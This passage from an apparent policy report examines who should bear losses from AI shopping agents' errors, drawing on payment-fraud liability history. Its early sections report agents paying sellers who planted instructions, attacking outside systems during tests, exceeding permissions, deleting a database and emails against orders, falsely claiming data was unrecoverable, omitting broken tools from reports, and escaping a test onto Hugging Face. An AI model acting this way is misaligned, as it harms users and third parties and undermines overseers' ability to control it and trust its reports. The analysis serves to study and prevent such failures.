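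In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers simulated a market where agents acted for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Some models sent all their payments to dishonest sellers who had planted instructions in messages to the agents, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by collecting several offers before showing any to the customer's agent. Both experiments used models that are more than a year old, so newer agents may choose better.

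Payment firms know less about the purchase, but they can enforce a price limit and check whether a seller has a history of complaints. They can also hold unusual payments, although there is little good evidence on how well this works for agents. Because errors are rare, a filter can hold many more good orders than wrong ones. If one order in 10,000 is wrong, a filter that catches 40% of the wrong orders but also holds 1% of the good ones would hold about 250 good orders for every wrong one it stopped.

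Holding payments makes more sense when they are large and hard to reverse. Delaying a $10,000 payment to an unknown seller for a pair of Nikes by a day does the customer little harm. Knowing that an agent is making the purchase could also help, because an order that looks normal for a person may be unusual for an agent with a narrow task.

### What users can write and check

Clear instructions help prevent errors. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

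OpenAI found a similar difference with *dots*, its always-on agents. Dots behaved correctly in all 17 cases where a user explicitly changed their permissions partway through a task, but did worse when they had to infer the change from context. They went moderately beyond their task in 8.6% of runs with five other tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. Users can lower this risk by restating limits for each new job, and deployers can lower it for everyone by starting each job afresh.

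But a typed instruction is less reliable than a setting. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway. Yue thought the agent had lost the instruction when it compressed its record of a long session.

Users can also catch errors when the agent asks for approval. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests, and described how people stop paying close attention after many prompts. The 93% figure suggests that most prompts interrupt people unnecessarily, but it does not by itself prove carelessness. If only one request in 10,000 were wrong, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.99% of them.

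Many users stop approving individual steps once they know the agent. In another Anthropic study from 2026, new users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which works only while they are watching. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes leaving his desk while an agent looked into a display fault and returning to find it opening browser windows he had not asked for. The agent did no harm, but it could have done a lot of harm in those few minutes.

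The design of a warning affects how many people heed it. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), a large study of web browsers by Akhawe and Felt, found that Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about insecure connections, compared with 33% for Firefox users. The browsers differed in several ways, including whether they remembered earlier exceptions, so wording does not explain the whole gap. Still, the result suggests that the company that designs an approval screen has a lot of influence over whether users read it.

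Checking afterwards is harder if the agent's report is wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, several agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. OpenAI gave its models questions that needed a web search while the search tool was broken. GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention the broken tool in 77.8% of its answers, and Astra in 1.6%. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the newer GPT-6.2 models are more likely than Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. A user who wants to check a purchase should therefore read the seller's confirmation email instead of the agent's summary.

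### Three incidents

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest eggs he could have delivered. He had given it access to his account with the grocery service Instacart. Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking, for $31.43 including delivery and fees. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask before completing a purchase, and admitted that the safeguard had failed.

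The earliest easy precaution would have been for Operator's software to block any checkout the user had not approved. Only OpenAI, as the deployer, could have added this block for every user, and approval would have taken each user a few seconds per purchase. Fowler could have removed his saved card, but he had good reason to rely on OpenAI's promise. Instacart probably saw an ordinary order from a customer's account.

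In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had repeatedly told it to make no more changes. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it.

Replit could have kept the live database separate from the one used for testing, so that the agent had nothing important to delete. This is standard practice in software, and Replit introduced it for its customers soon afterwards. Lemkin had already given the clearest instruction he could. An undo function let him recover the database and lose only some time, but he nearly didn't use it because of the agent's false answer.

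**An escape from a test.** OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, as FBC News reported. According to OpenAI's system card, the incident centred on very difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI later planted decoy targets around the hardest of these problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, made a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did.

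Here the best early precautions were stronger isolation and a monitor that could alert staff to stop the agents. Only OpenAI could take them, because it was the developer and ran the test. Hugging Face could have improved its own security, but it had no part in the test and no reason to expect the attack. OpenAI added both precautions afterwards. It had also paused a large training run, which it restarted on August 28 once new safety and security requirements were in place. Taking these steps before the incident would probably have been much cheaper.

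### Precautions that overlap

The example with 20 deployers assumed that retraining and a confirmation step work independently, but OpenAI's workplace test suggests that they prevent many of the same errors. The confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. The same cut for Astra, the better model, would have lowered its rate from 6.8% to 1.3%, but the rate fell only to 4.3%. Each measure therefore seems to prevent fewer additional errors once the other is in place.

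Even with the policy in place for both models, Astra's rate was 42% lower than Sol's, far more than the one-eighth reduction that would justify retraining in the invented example. But the overlap makes it harder for a court to name one cheapest cost avoider, because which party that is depends on what the others have already done.

Approval prompts and automated review can also partly replace each other. A deployer with good automated review can ask the user for approval less often, and the user may then read the remaining prompts more carefully. A second set of prompts at the bank could make the user read them less carefully.

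Other precautions work better together. Training makes errors rarer, a spending limit reduces the loss from each one, and an undo function recovers some of the remaining losses. Clear instructions are more effective when the agent has learned to respect limits. If an outsider hides instructions on a marketplace page, a model that resists them protects most visitors, and the marketplace protects the rest by removing the page.

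These studies count how many errors a precaution stops, but they usually don't measure how long users spend on prompts, how many good purchases fail or how much extra computing a monitor needs. Anthropic's figure for wrongly blocked actions is an exception. Without more figures like it, the best guide is how widely a party can apply a precaution, which favours a single change by a deployer over a check that users repeat for every order.

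On that basis, the deployer can probably prevent three of the four kinds of error at the lowest cost. It has both the instruction and the order, and it can enforce limits in software. When an agent invents a fact, the deployer often has the correct answer in its own records, as Air Canada did. The developer is better placed to deal with hidden instructions, because it can train every copy of a model to resist them. The developer also matters more when a capable agent finds a way around its permissions, as in the Hugging Face incident.

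| Error | Model developer | Deployer | Platform | Payment firm | User | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | Trains the model to ask when unsure | **Cheapest:** compares the order with the instruction | Questions odd quantities | Enforces a price limit | States the quantity and total | Moderate: simulated tasks, little on cost |
| Invented fact | Trains the model to admit gaps | **Cheapest:** checks answers against its records | Corrects its own listings | Can do little | Checks important claims | Weak: few tests involve purchases |
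| Exceeded permission | Trains the model to respect limits | **Cheapest:** enforces limits in software | Restricts what visiting agents can do | Blocks charges above a set limit | Sets the limits | Fairly strong on effect, weak on cost |
| Manipulation by an outsider | **Cheapest:** trains the model to resist hidden instructions | Restricts websites and payments | Removes planted instructions from its pages | Holds payments to suspicious sellers | Can do little | Strong for models, weak for platforms and payment firms |

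## What liability caps did to fraud, care and security spending

A party that can prevent losses cheaply may not do so unless it has to pay for them. Supporters of liability caps say that limiting customers' losses made payment firms invest in security without making customers careless. The record of older payment methods mostly supports the claim about investment, though the size of the effect is uncertain. There is little sign that customers became careless, but nobody has measured this well.

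### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

The best-known comparison comes from *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), a survey by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson of how criminals steal from cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund it unless it could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them.

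Anderson argued that this made British banks worse at security. They kept no central records of complaints, so they could not spot patterns of fraud. Staff could steal cards and PINs with little fear of being caught. Most disputed withdrawals happened near the customer's home or work. That would be expected if the thief worked at the local branch, but the banks took it as proof that the customer had been careless.

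The banks also seem to have had little idea how often their machines went wrong. In June 1992, a British minister said they made no more than two errors in three million withdrawals. By the time Anderson wrote, a lawsuit by hundreds of customers had pushed the official estimate up to 1 in 34,000, more than 40 times the minister's figure. Anderson guessed the rate was 1 in 10,000.

According to Anderson, the duty to refund encouraged US banks to adopt encryption and video cameras. False claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year, which Anderson called minor. If that average held across the roughly 10,000 US banks in the Visa and Mastercard networks, the total would have been about $150 million a year.

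In his 2001 essay *Why Information Security Is Hard*, Anderson wrote that US banks, which were liable for fraud, suffered much less of it than European banks while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. This is plausible, since a bank that covers fraud losses has a reason to choose measures that prevent fraud, while a bank that expects to blame customers in court may prefer measures that look most secure.

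The evidence for this is thin. Anderson relied on interviews with former bank staff and criminals, victims' statements and published sources, and he was also a paid expert for the customers suing the British banks. The 1993 paper does not compare the two countries' security budgets. US banks had security gaps too. At least 1,000 of them processed their own card payments, but by late 1990 only 300 processing centres had bought the standard device for keeping PINs secret from a bank's own programmers. The comparison is more convincing as an explanation of how a bank that rejects every complaint fails to learn about its own faults.

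### US card fraud and who pays for it

Fraud losses on US cards were 11.76 cents per $100 spent in 2015, according to Nilson Report figures cited in PYMNTS's *Credit, Debit Card Fraud Losses Reached $21.84 Billion Last Year*. Later totals from the Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, imply a rate of about 11.0 cents in 2023 (*Card Fraud Losses Worldwide in 2023*, 2024). Its figures for the US shares of world card spending and fraud imply about 10.2 cents in 2024, compared with 5.1 cents in the rest of the world (*Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion*, 2026).

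The caps probably do not explain why the US rate is twice as high, because EU law also limits a cardholder's loss from most unauthorized payments to €50, unless the cardholder was grossly negligent. The Nilson Report's *Payment Card Fraud Losses Approach $34 Billion* (2025) blames American merchants and card issuers for their reluctance to use the strictest anti-fraud technology.

Debit cards have done worse than cards as a whole. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* has figures from banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Multiplying each party's share of the losses by the overall fraud rate gives its loss per $100 of spending:

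| Who bore the loss | Share in 2011 | Share in 2023 | Loss per $100 in 2011 | Loss per $100 in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card issuers | 59.8% | 28.3% | 4.7 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Merchants | 38.3% | 49.9% | 3.0 cents | 8.8 cents |
| Cardholders | Under 1.8% | 21.8% | 0.1 cents | 3.8 cents |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 7.8 cents | 17.6 cents |

Fraud more than doubled, but banks' losses per $100 hardly changed. Merchants' losses rose mainly because people bought more online, where the merchant usually bears the loss.

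The rise in cardholders' losses is harder to explain, because the laws and network rules that protect them did not change between 2011 and 2021. Prepaid cards account for some of it. Fraud took more than $3 of every $100 spent on them in 2023, and cardholders bore 56.3% of that. But cardholders' losses have also been rising on ordinary debit cards, according to a February 2026 briefing from the Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. An earlier Kansas City Fed briefing suggests that customers may have become slower to report fraud or banks stricter about refunds, but it does not identify the cause. If banks are refusing more claims, the caps protect customers less than the law suggests.

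The Federal Reserve found that banks also spent more per payment on fraud prevention in 2023 than in 2011. Banks that spent a cent or less per payment on prevention accounted for 34.5% of the payments it studied in 2021 and 10.6% in 2023. One would expect firms that pay for fraud to spend more on preventing it when fraud is rising. But the caps stayed the same throughout, so these figures cannot show how much banks would have spent without them.

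### The chip card rule of 2015

The October 2015 change in US card liability rules gives a better test. Criminals can easily copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes a counterfeit much harder to use. Before the change, the card issuer usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit card in a shop. The card networks then moved that loss to the merchant if the issuer had provided a chip card and the merchant had no terminal that could read it. If both sides had adopted chips, or neither had, the issuer still paid.

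Chip payments grew quickly, from 3.2% of in-person card spending in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, according to *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). By 2022, almost 90% of in-person payments with credit cards and ordinary debit cards used a chip.

In-person fraud fell in the first year, but fraud online and by phone rose by more:

| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
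|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Online and by phone | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Total per $100 of spending | 13.55 cents | 13.46 cents |

Criminals seem to have moved online, but some of the growth in online fraud would probably have happened without the rule. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) covers ordinary debit cards over a longer period. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, online fraud rose from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before the rule could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years.

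The fall in counterfeiting did not last on those networks. Counterfeit debit fraud fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, then rose to 9.1 cents in 2021. It was 8.0 cents in 2023. On networks that traditionally use PINs, it fell from 3.2 cents in 2015 to 2.2 cents in 2023. In France and Australia, the rate for credit and debit cards was around 0.1 cents in 2021.

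One reason is that US cards kept their magnetic stripes. Criminals can damage a card's chip and put stolen data on its stripe, so that the terminal reads the stripe instead. The bank generally bears the resulting loss, so a merchant with a chip terminal has little reason to refuse the stripe. Petrol stations also had until October 2020 to upgrade. The other big difference is that many countries introduced chips together with PINs, while Visa and Mastercard in the United States asked for a signature and then stopped requiring one in 2018. Fraud with lost and stolen debit cards on the networks without PINs tripled, from 1.6 cents per $100 in 2015 to 4.8 cents in 2023.

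The rule was very effective at getting merchants to buy terminals, because a terminal let them avoid the loss, but it gave them much less reason to care whether fraud fell. A rule for agents could go wrong in the same way. If deployers could escape liability by adding a confirmation screen, they would add one whether or not users read it.

### Refunds for tricked customers in Britain

The chip rule moved losses between businesses and did not change customers' liability. Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most customers whom a scammer tricks into sending money from their account. Before then, customers had often borne these losses themselves.

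Suppose a customer sends a scammer £2,000 for a car that does not exist. The customer's bank normally has to refund the money within five business days, and can claim £1,000 from the firm where the scammer held an account. The bank does not have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. It can also hold back up to £100 and can refuse customers who took too little care, for example by ignoring a specific warning, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it hard to protect themselves.

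Many large banks were already refunding customers under a voluntary code. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of what their customers lost to these scams, while most other firms refunded 17%. The new rule therefore changed much more for most firms outside the code than for its members.

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which introduced the rule, commissioned a study of its first year. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares it with the situation in 2023:

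| Measure | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams | – | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Firms' yearly costs, apart from refunds | – | £44–56 million higher |
| Yearly losses to scams using foreign accounts, which the rule does not cover | £21 million | £60 million |

Most of the extra cost, £31–42 million, went on detecting and preventing fraud. Firms spent between 60p and 77p for every £1 reduction in scam losses. Their total spending on refunds did not change, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller loss.

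Interviews support the idea that liability led to the spending. One firm outside the voluntary code said the rule was "the main driver behind the investment". Its chief executive ordered a review, and the firm added new detection models and began holding risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Banks that already refunded customers mostly said the rule sped up work they had planned. The change was clearest among firms that held scammers' accounts, because they had rarely paid anything before.

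The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked. It probably is, but firms with unusually bad figures in one period often do better in the next anyway, and they have more room to improve.

Since October 2023, the PSR has also published how much fraud the largest banking groups have and how well they treat victims. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with competitors, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication led them to prevent more fraud, or that customers left the banks that did badly. Publishing error rates for shopping agents may likewise do little to make customers switch.

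It is unclear how much of the 21% fall the refund rule caused. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there were no exempt firms to compare against. A service that checks the recipient's name against the account also expanded during the period. And the study covers only one year, too short to capture investment scams that victims may take 18 months to report.

Some scammers probably also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. On the basic figures, the benefits exceed the costs by £17–29 million a year. If the rule caused all the increase in foreign scams, and also reduced scams that victims haven't reported yet, the result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is higher, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That seems reasonable, but the financial gain could still be close to zero.

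The official refund rate looks better than customers' experience because it leaves out claims that firms decided were not eligible. The PSR (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, in the first 18 months. Measured against all confirmed scams, refund rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, although some of the gap reflects differences in record-keeping. The PSR planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

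### The Zelle dispute

In the United States, by contrast, customers tricked into sending a scammer money through Zelle usually have no right to a refund. Zelle is a service for sending money between US bank accounts, and seven large banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. In 2022, Senator Elizabeth Warren published data showing that three banks had refunded customers in fewer than one in ten of the roughly 36,000 such scams reported to them over 18 months.

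In mid-2023, after pressure from Congress, the Zelle network began requiring banks to refund some victims of impostors, such as callers who pretend to be from the bank. Early Warning, which runs Zelle, said that the rate of reported fraud and scams fell by nearly half that year. If so, scams fell faster on Zelle than in Britain, even though Congress had passed no new law.

This figure is weaker evidence against a legal duty than it seems. It comes from the company, and customers who don't expect a refund may not report a scam. The network also had its own refund rule for half the year and good reason to fear a stricter one from the government, so the threat of liability may partly explain the figure.

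The threat from federal regulators has since faded. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Early Warning and three of its owners in December 2024 for failing to protect customers, but dropped the case in March 2025. New York's attorney general sued Early Warning in August 2025, alleging that fraudsters had stolen more than $1 billion through Zelle between 2017 and 2023.

Zelle also shows that a cap can fail in cases it clearly covers. A Senate subcommittee looked at claims from customers of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo who said they had not made the disputed payment. The banks refunded 62% of the disputed money in 2019, but only 38% in 2023. Some of these claims may have been false or mistaken. But the bank decides first whether the customer authorized a payment, and few customers will go to court if it gets this wrong.

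### Did customers become careless?

Frontier Economics found no evidence that British customers took less care after the refund rule. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and only 0.5% because the customer had lied about being scammed. Losses to these scams are about £350 million a year, so proven false claims come to roughly £2 million.

These figures are reassuring but not conclusive, because the 3% depends partly on how firms judge claims. Firms said the standard of care was hard to apply even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others rejected none for that reason.

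Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the refund rule existed. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, so moral hazard could grow as more of them learn about it. Small scams, mostly involving fake purchases, increased in spring and summer 2025. People may have been taking more chances with small sums, but scammers were also persuading victims to make several small payments instead of one large one.

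US cardholders have had far longer to learn about their protection, and the rise in their losses might partly reflect slow reporting. Even so, cardholders have little incentive to be careless about theft because, as Mann said, claiming a refund is a nuisance and the bank may refuse it.

Britain's experience with cash machines suggests that moral hazard can be a bigger problem when banks can blame customers for fraud than when customers' liability is capped, because banks control much more of the payment system than customers do.

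### Higher fees, delays and closed accounts

Banks may pass on the losses that a cap puts on them. US rules let large banks charge a merchant up to 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase for a debit payment, and another cent if they meet fraud-prevention standards. The 0.05% is meant to cover the bank's fraud losses, an arrangement that the Merchants Payments Coalition's *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants* criticizes. This part of the fee comes to 5 cents per $100, almost exactly what the average large bank lost to debit fraud in 2023.

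So merchants already pay for the banks' share of debit fraud as well as the half they bear directly, and they probably pass some of the cost on to shoppers. The banks still have a reason to prevent fraud, because a bank with below-average losses can charge the same fee and keep the difference.

In Britain, the extra costs other than refunds come to about £1 per adult a year. Most firms could absorb them, but at one firm the increase in refunds alone equalled 2.6% of revenue. Some smaller firms worried that such costs would keep new competitors out, though Frontier Economics found no clear evidence of this so far.

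British firms also delayed or questioned more payments, mainly risky ones such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges. Use of the payment system kept growing, so the extra checks don't seem to have driven many people away. Another concern was that firms might stop serving customers they considered risky. Frontier Economics could not measure how much harder it became to get banking services, so nobody knows how many people lost an account because of the rule.

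Refusals would probably be a bigger problem with agents, because some US banks already block them and refusing an agent is much easier than turning away a customer.

### How far this applies to agents

These rules deal mainly with crime, so they are more relevant to agents that an outsider has hijacked than to honest mistakes. The British refund rule excludes ordinary disputes about the quality, delivery or terms of goods, so the user who received ten parts from a genuine seller would get no refund.

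In one respect, precautions should work better against an AI agent's mistakes than against fraud, because nobody is trying to defeat them. When chip cards made shops safer, criminals could try online stores, and when British banks made domestic scams harder, scammers could use foreign accounts. A confirmation step meant to catch misread quantities may still become less effective if the deployer changes models or users stop reading it.

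Moral hazard, however, could be worse with agents than with stolen cards. People gain nothing from having a card stolen, but delegating a task to an agent saves them time, so free cover could encourage them to delegate carelessly. It could also encourage claims from people who have changed their minds. The low rate of proven false claims in Britain is therefore only a rough guide to what would happen with agents. Making users bear a small share of each loss and keeping a record of their instructions would matter more for agents than for stolen cards.

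The biggest difference is that US banks controlled much of the system whose losses they covered, while a user's bank has little control over someone else's agent. The British rule has a milder version of this problem, because about 69% of scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms, which do not have to contribute to refunds. Many of Frontier Economics' interviewees complained that the rule puts pressure on only one part of the chain. Singapore makes phone companies, as well as banks, pay for some phishing losses.

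When an agent makes an honest mistake, its deployer is in a position more like that of those US banks than the user's bank is. The evidence from payments therefore supports capping users' losses, but it doesn't show that banks should pay the rest.

None of these cases isolates the effect of a cap. Britain and the United States differed in many ways besides who paid for disputed withdrawals, the chip rule came with a new technology, and British firms were already improving their fraud controls. But together the cases suggest that firms acted when losses moved to them, mostly in ways that reduced their own bills.

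## How each rule changes spending on safety

If the companies behind AI agents also respond mainly to the costs they bear themselves, we can work out which precautions they would buy under each liability rule.

### Who would spend what

The table below uses the example of 20 deployers that share a model. Without precautions, their agents cause $4 million in losses a year. The table assumes that each party takes a precaution only if doing so saves it money, that everyone can pay what they owe, and that no contract moves the loss afterwards. It leaves out free precautions such as spending limits.

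| Loss first falls on | Model developer | Deployers | Platform | Payment firm | Users | Losses plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4 million |
| Payment firm | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1.2 million to hold odd orders | $0 | $3.6 million |
| Deployers | $0 | $800,000 on confirmation steps | $0 | $0 | Time spent on prompts (counted under deployers) | $2 million |
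| Model developer | $150,000 on retraining | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.15 million |

If the loss stays with users, nobody spends on precautions, because checking every order costs users more than it saves and no other party bears any of the loss. Deployers might still add the confirmation step if errors drove customers away, which can happen. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how a support chatbot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule that limited each subscription to one device. Many customers cancelled, and the company apologized and paid refunds. But those customers all heard about the same error, whereas purchasing errors are scattered. Someone who gives an agent 100 tasks a year will encounter a $2,000 error about once a century, which is too rarely to learn which agent is better.

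If the payment firm pays for the losses, it holds unusual orders, because doing so costs $1.2 million and prevents $1.6 million in losses. Deployers still do nothing, although their precaution would prevent much more loss per dollar. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the general problem that when several parties can reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

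Deployers add the confirmation step if they have to pay for mistakes. If the developer pays instead, it retrains the model and deployers drop the step. The total costs are so close that a small change in the figures could reverse their order. If retraining prevented 55% of errors instead of 50%, charging the developer would cost $1.95 million in total, slightly less than charging deployers.

The platform spends nothing under any of the four rules because it bears none of the loss. No rule leads to both retraining and confirmation steps, although that combination is the cheapest at $1.55 million.

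### When a contract caps what the developer owes

Charging deployers and letting them recover money from the developer can produce both precautions. With the confirmation step in place, the 20 deployers still lose $60,000 each, or $1.2 million in total. If they can recover all of it, spending $150,000 on retraining saves the developer $600,000, so it retrains. Only deployers that keep the confirmation step should have this right, because deployers that could recover their losses without the step would have no reason to pay for it.

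If the developer's contracts cap recovery at $5,000 per deployer, the developer owes its 20 deployers a total of $100,000 without retraining. With retraining, each deployer would still lose $30,000, which is above the cap, so the developer would still owe $100,000. Because retraining wouldn't reduce what it owes, the developer doesn't do it.

| What the developer owes | Without retraining | After retraining | Saving | Does it retrain? |
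|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole loss | $1.2 million | $600,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Up to $5,000 per deployer | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | No |
| Up to $35,000 per deployer | $700,000 | $600,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 30% of every loss | $360,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | Yes |

The third row shows that a developer can owe a lot of money and still have too little reason to prevent errors, because its incentive depends on how much its bill falls when it prevents them. The cap would have to be above $37,500 per deployer before retraining paid for itself, while a 30% share makes retraining worthwhile with a much smaller bill. The caps in AI companies' consumer terms, usually a few hundred dollars at most, are closer to the cap in the second row. Trout's proposed cap for catastrophes is different because it is far above what the developer could pay.

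A 30% share for the developer also leaves each deployer with enough of the loss to justify the confirmation step. After retraining, the step costs each deployer $40,000 and saves it 70% of $70,000, or $49,000. In this example, both precautions are worthwhile if the developer's share is between 25% and about 43%.

Companies can usually choose how much to spend on a precaution. A company that bears 70% of the losses will stop testing when another $1 of tests saves it only $1, even though that $1 would still save about $1.43 in total. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarizes a general result from the economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 work. If nobody can observe how much effort each party makes, and the shares must add up to the whole, no way of sharing generally gives everyone the full incentive.

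Sharing also fails if too few victims claim. If only half of the losses led to claims, the developer would retrain only if it bore more than half of each claim. Once it had retrained, the deployers would drop the confirmation step even if they bore the full cost of each claim, so no split would produce both precautions. *Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model where contestants and their managers share the fine for cheating. Sharing can reduce cheating when the expected fine is high, but it never helps when the fine is low. It can even increase cheating then, because the contestants risk less and the managers still risk too little.

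### Whether deployers can pay for a safer model

A developer that isn't liable might also retrain the model if deployers would pay more for a safer one. Retraining saves deployers $600,000, and the developer would need to collect a quarter of that in higher fees. Two recent economic models reach different conclusions about this, mainly because they make different assumptions about what customers can see.

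In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one developer that supplies several competing deployers, which bear the cost of accidents. The developer decides how much to spend on safety training and then bargains with each deployer over its fee. Each deployer can add training that helps only its own products. A safer model saves deployers money, so the developer can charge more for it. But the developer gets only part of the gain, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Deployers tend to spend more than would maximize the industry's profit, because having fewer accidents lowers each deployer's costs and helps it take sales from the others.

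In Tsoy's model, dividing an existing liability differently between the developer and the deployers has no effect on safety. If the law moves some of the liability to the developer, the developer raises its fees and everyone's profits stay the same. This is Coase's argument again, and it depends on contracts that cover everything important, including how much each deployer spends on safety. Adding to the liability deployers already bear does change spending. It increases safety if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it can reduce safety if most of them are unavoidable, because it makes the business less profitable.

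In the second model, from *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), customers cannot see how much the developer has spent on accuracy. A professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, gets a recommendation from an AI system, can pay to check it, and then decides whether to take a step that could harm someone else. If the professional is liable, they check whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it can't charge more for an improvement that customers can't see.

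If the developer is liable instead, it invests in accuracy, but the professional may check too little. The professional may also check too much, because they still worry about their reputation and now use the system in cases where they would otherwise have avoided the risk. De Chiara and colleagues favour making the professional pay only if checking the output is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough to use unchecked, they would make the developer pay.

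They also consider making the developer pay only if the professional checked the output. This resembles letting deployers recover their losses only if they keep the confirmation step. A court must be able to verify the check. That is probably easier with a shopping agent, whose logs can record that a prompt appeared, than with a doctor who says they read a diagnosis carefully.

Deployers can see some of what developers do because the largest developers publish test results, but rare errors are hard to measure. In 10,000 test orders, a deployer would expect to see one error from a model that makes one mistake in 10,000, and would often see none from a model twice as reliable. One test of that size could easily rank the two models wrongly. A large deployer could run enough orders to tell them apart, so Tsoy's assumption suits large deployers better than the assumption of hidden accuracy, which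 suits small ones.

### When a standard for deployers backfires

A regulator could set minimum safety standards instead of relying on prices or liability. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak standard can make a product less safe if it applies only to the downstream company.

In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, much as a deployer does. The developer chooses a level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each improvement costs more than the one before. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two firms share in proportions they agreed on beforehand.

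Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, with every cost and revenue figure in the model set to 1. Without a standard, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Then a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now spend nothing on safety and rely on the specialist to do all the work. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves the 0.0625 it used to spend. Safety falls to 0.49, and the specialist's profit falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

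Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. In the version of the model where safety is the product's only quality, some weak standard will backfire whenever both firms get part of the revenue.

Standards for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the product is twice as safe as it was without a standard, and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms do not reach these levels voluntarily because each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half of the extra revenue. Each would like the other to do more, but neither can rely on the other's promise to do so.

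Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, an article by the study's lead author, compares the weak standard to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who may then become less careful. The article also points out that the model does not help choose between liability, audits and taxes.

Strict liability for deployers is less likely than a minimum standard to have this effect, because a deployer that pays for every error still gains from a safer model. The greater danger is a rule that frees deployers from liability once they meet an easy standard.

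In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for deployers never reduces anyone's spending on safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier study to that study's cost formula and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the deal probably matters too. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix their shares before the developer does any work, so a developer that does nothing still gets its full share. In Tsoy's model, the developer bargains after doing the work and gets a lower fee for a worse AI model. Most small deployers choose among AI models already on sale, which is closer to Tsoy's version.

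### Companies that cannot pay

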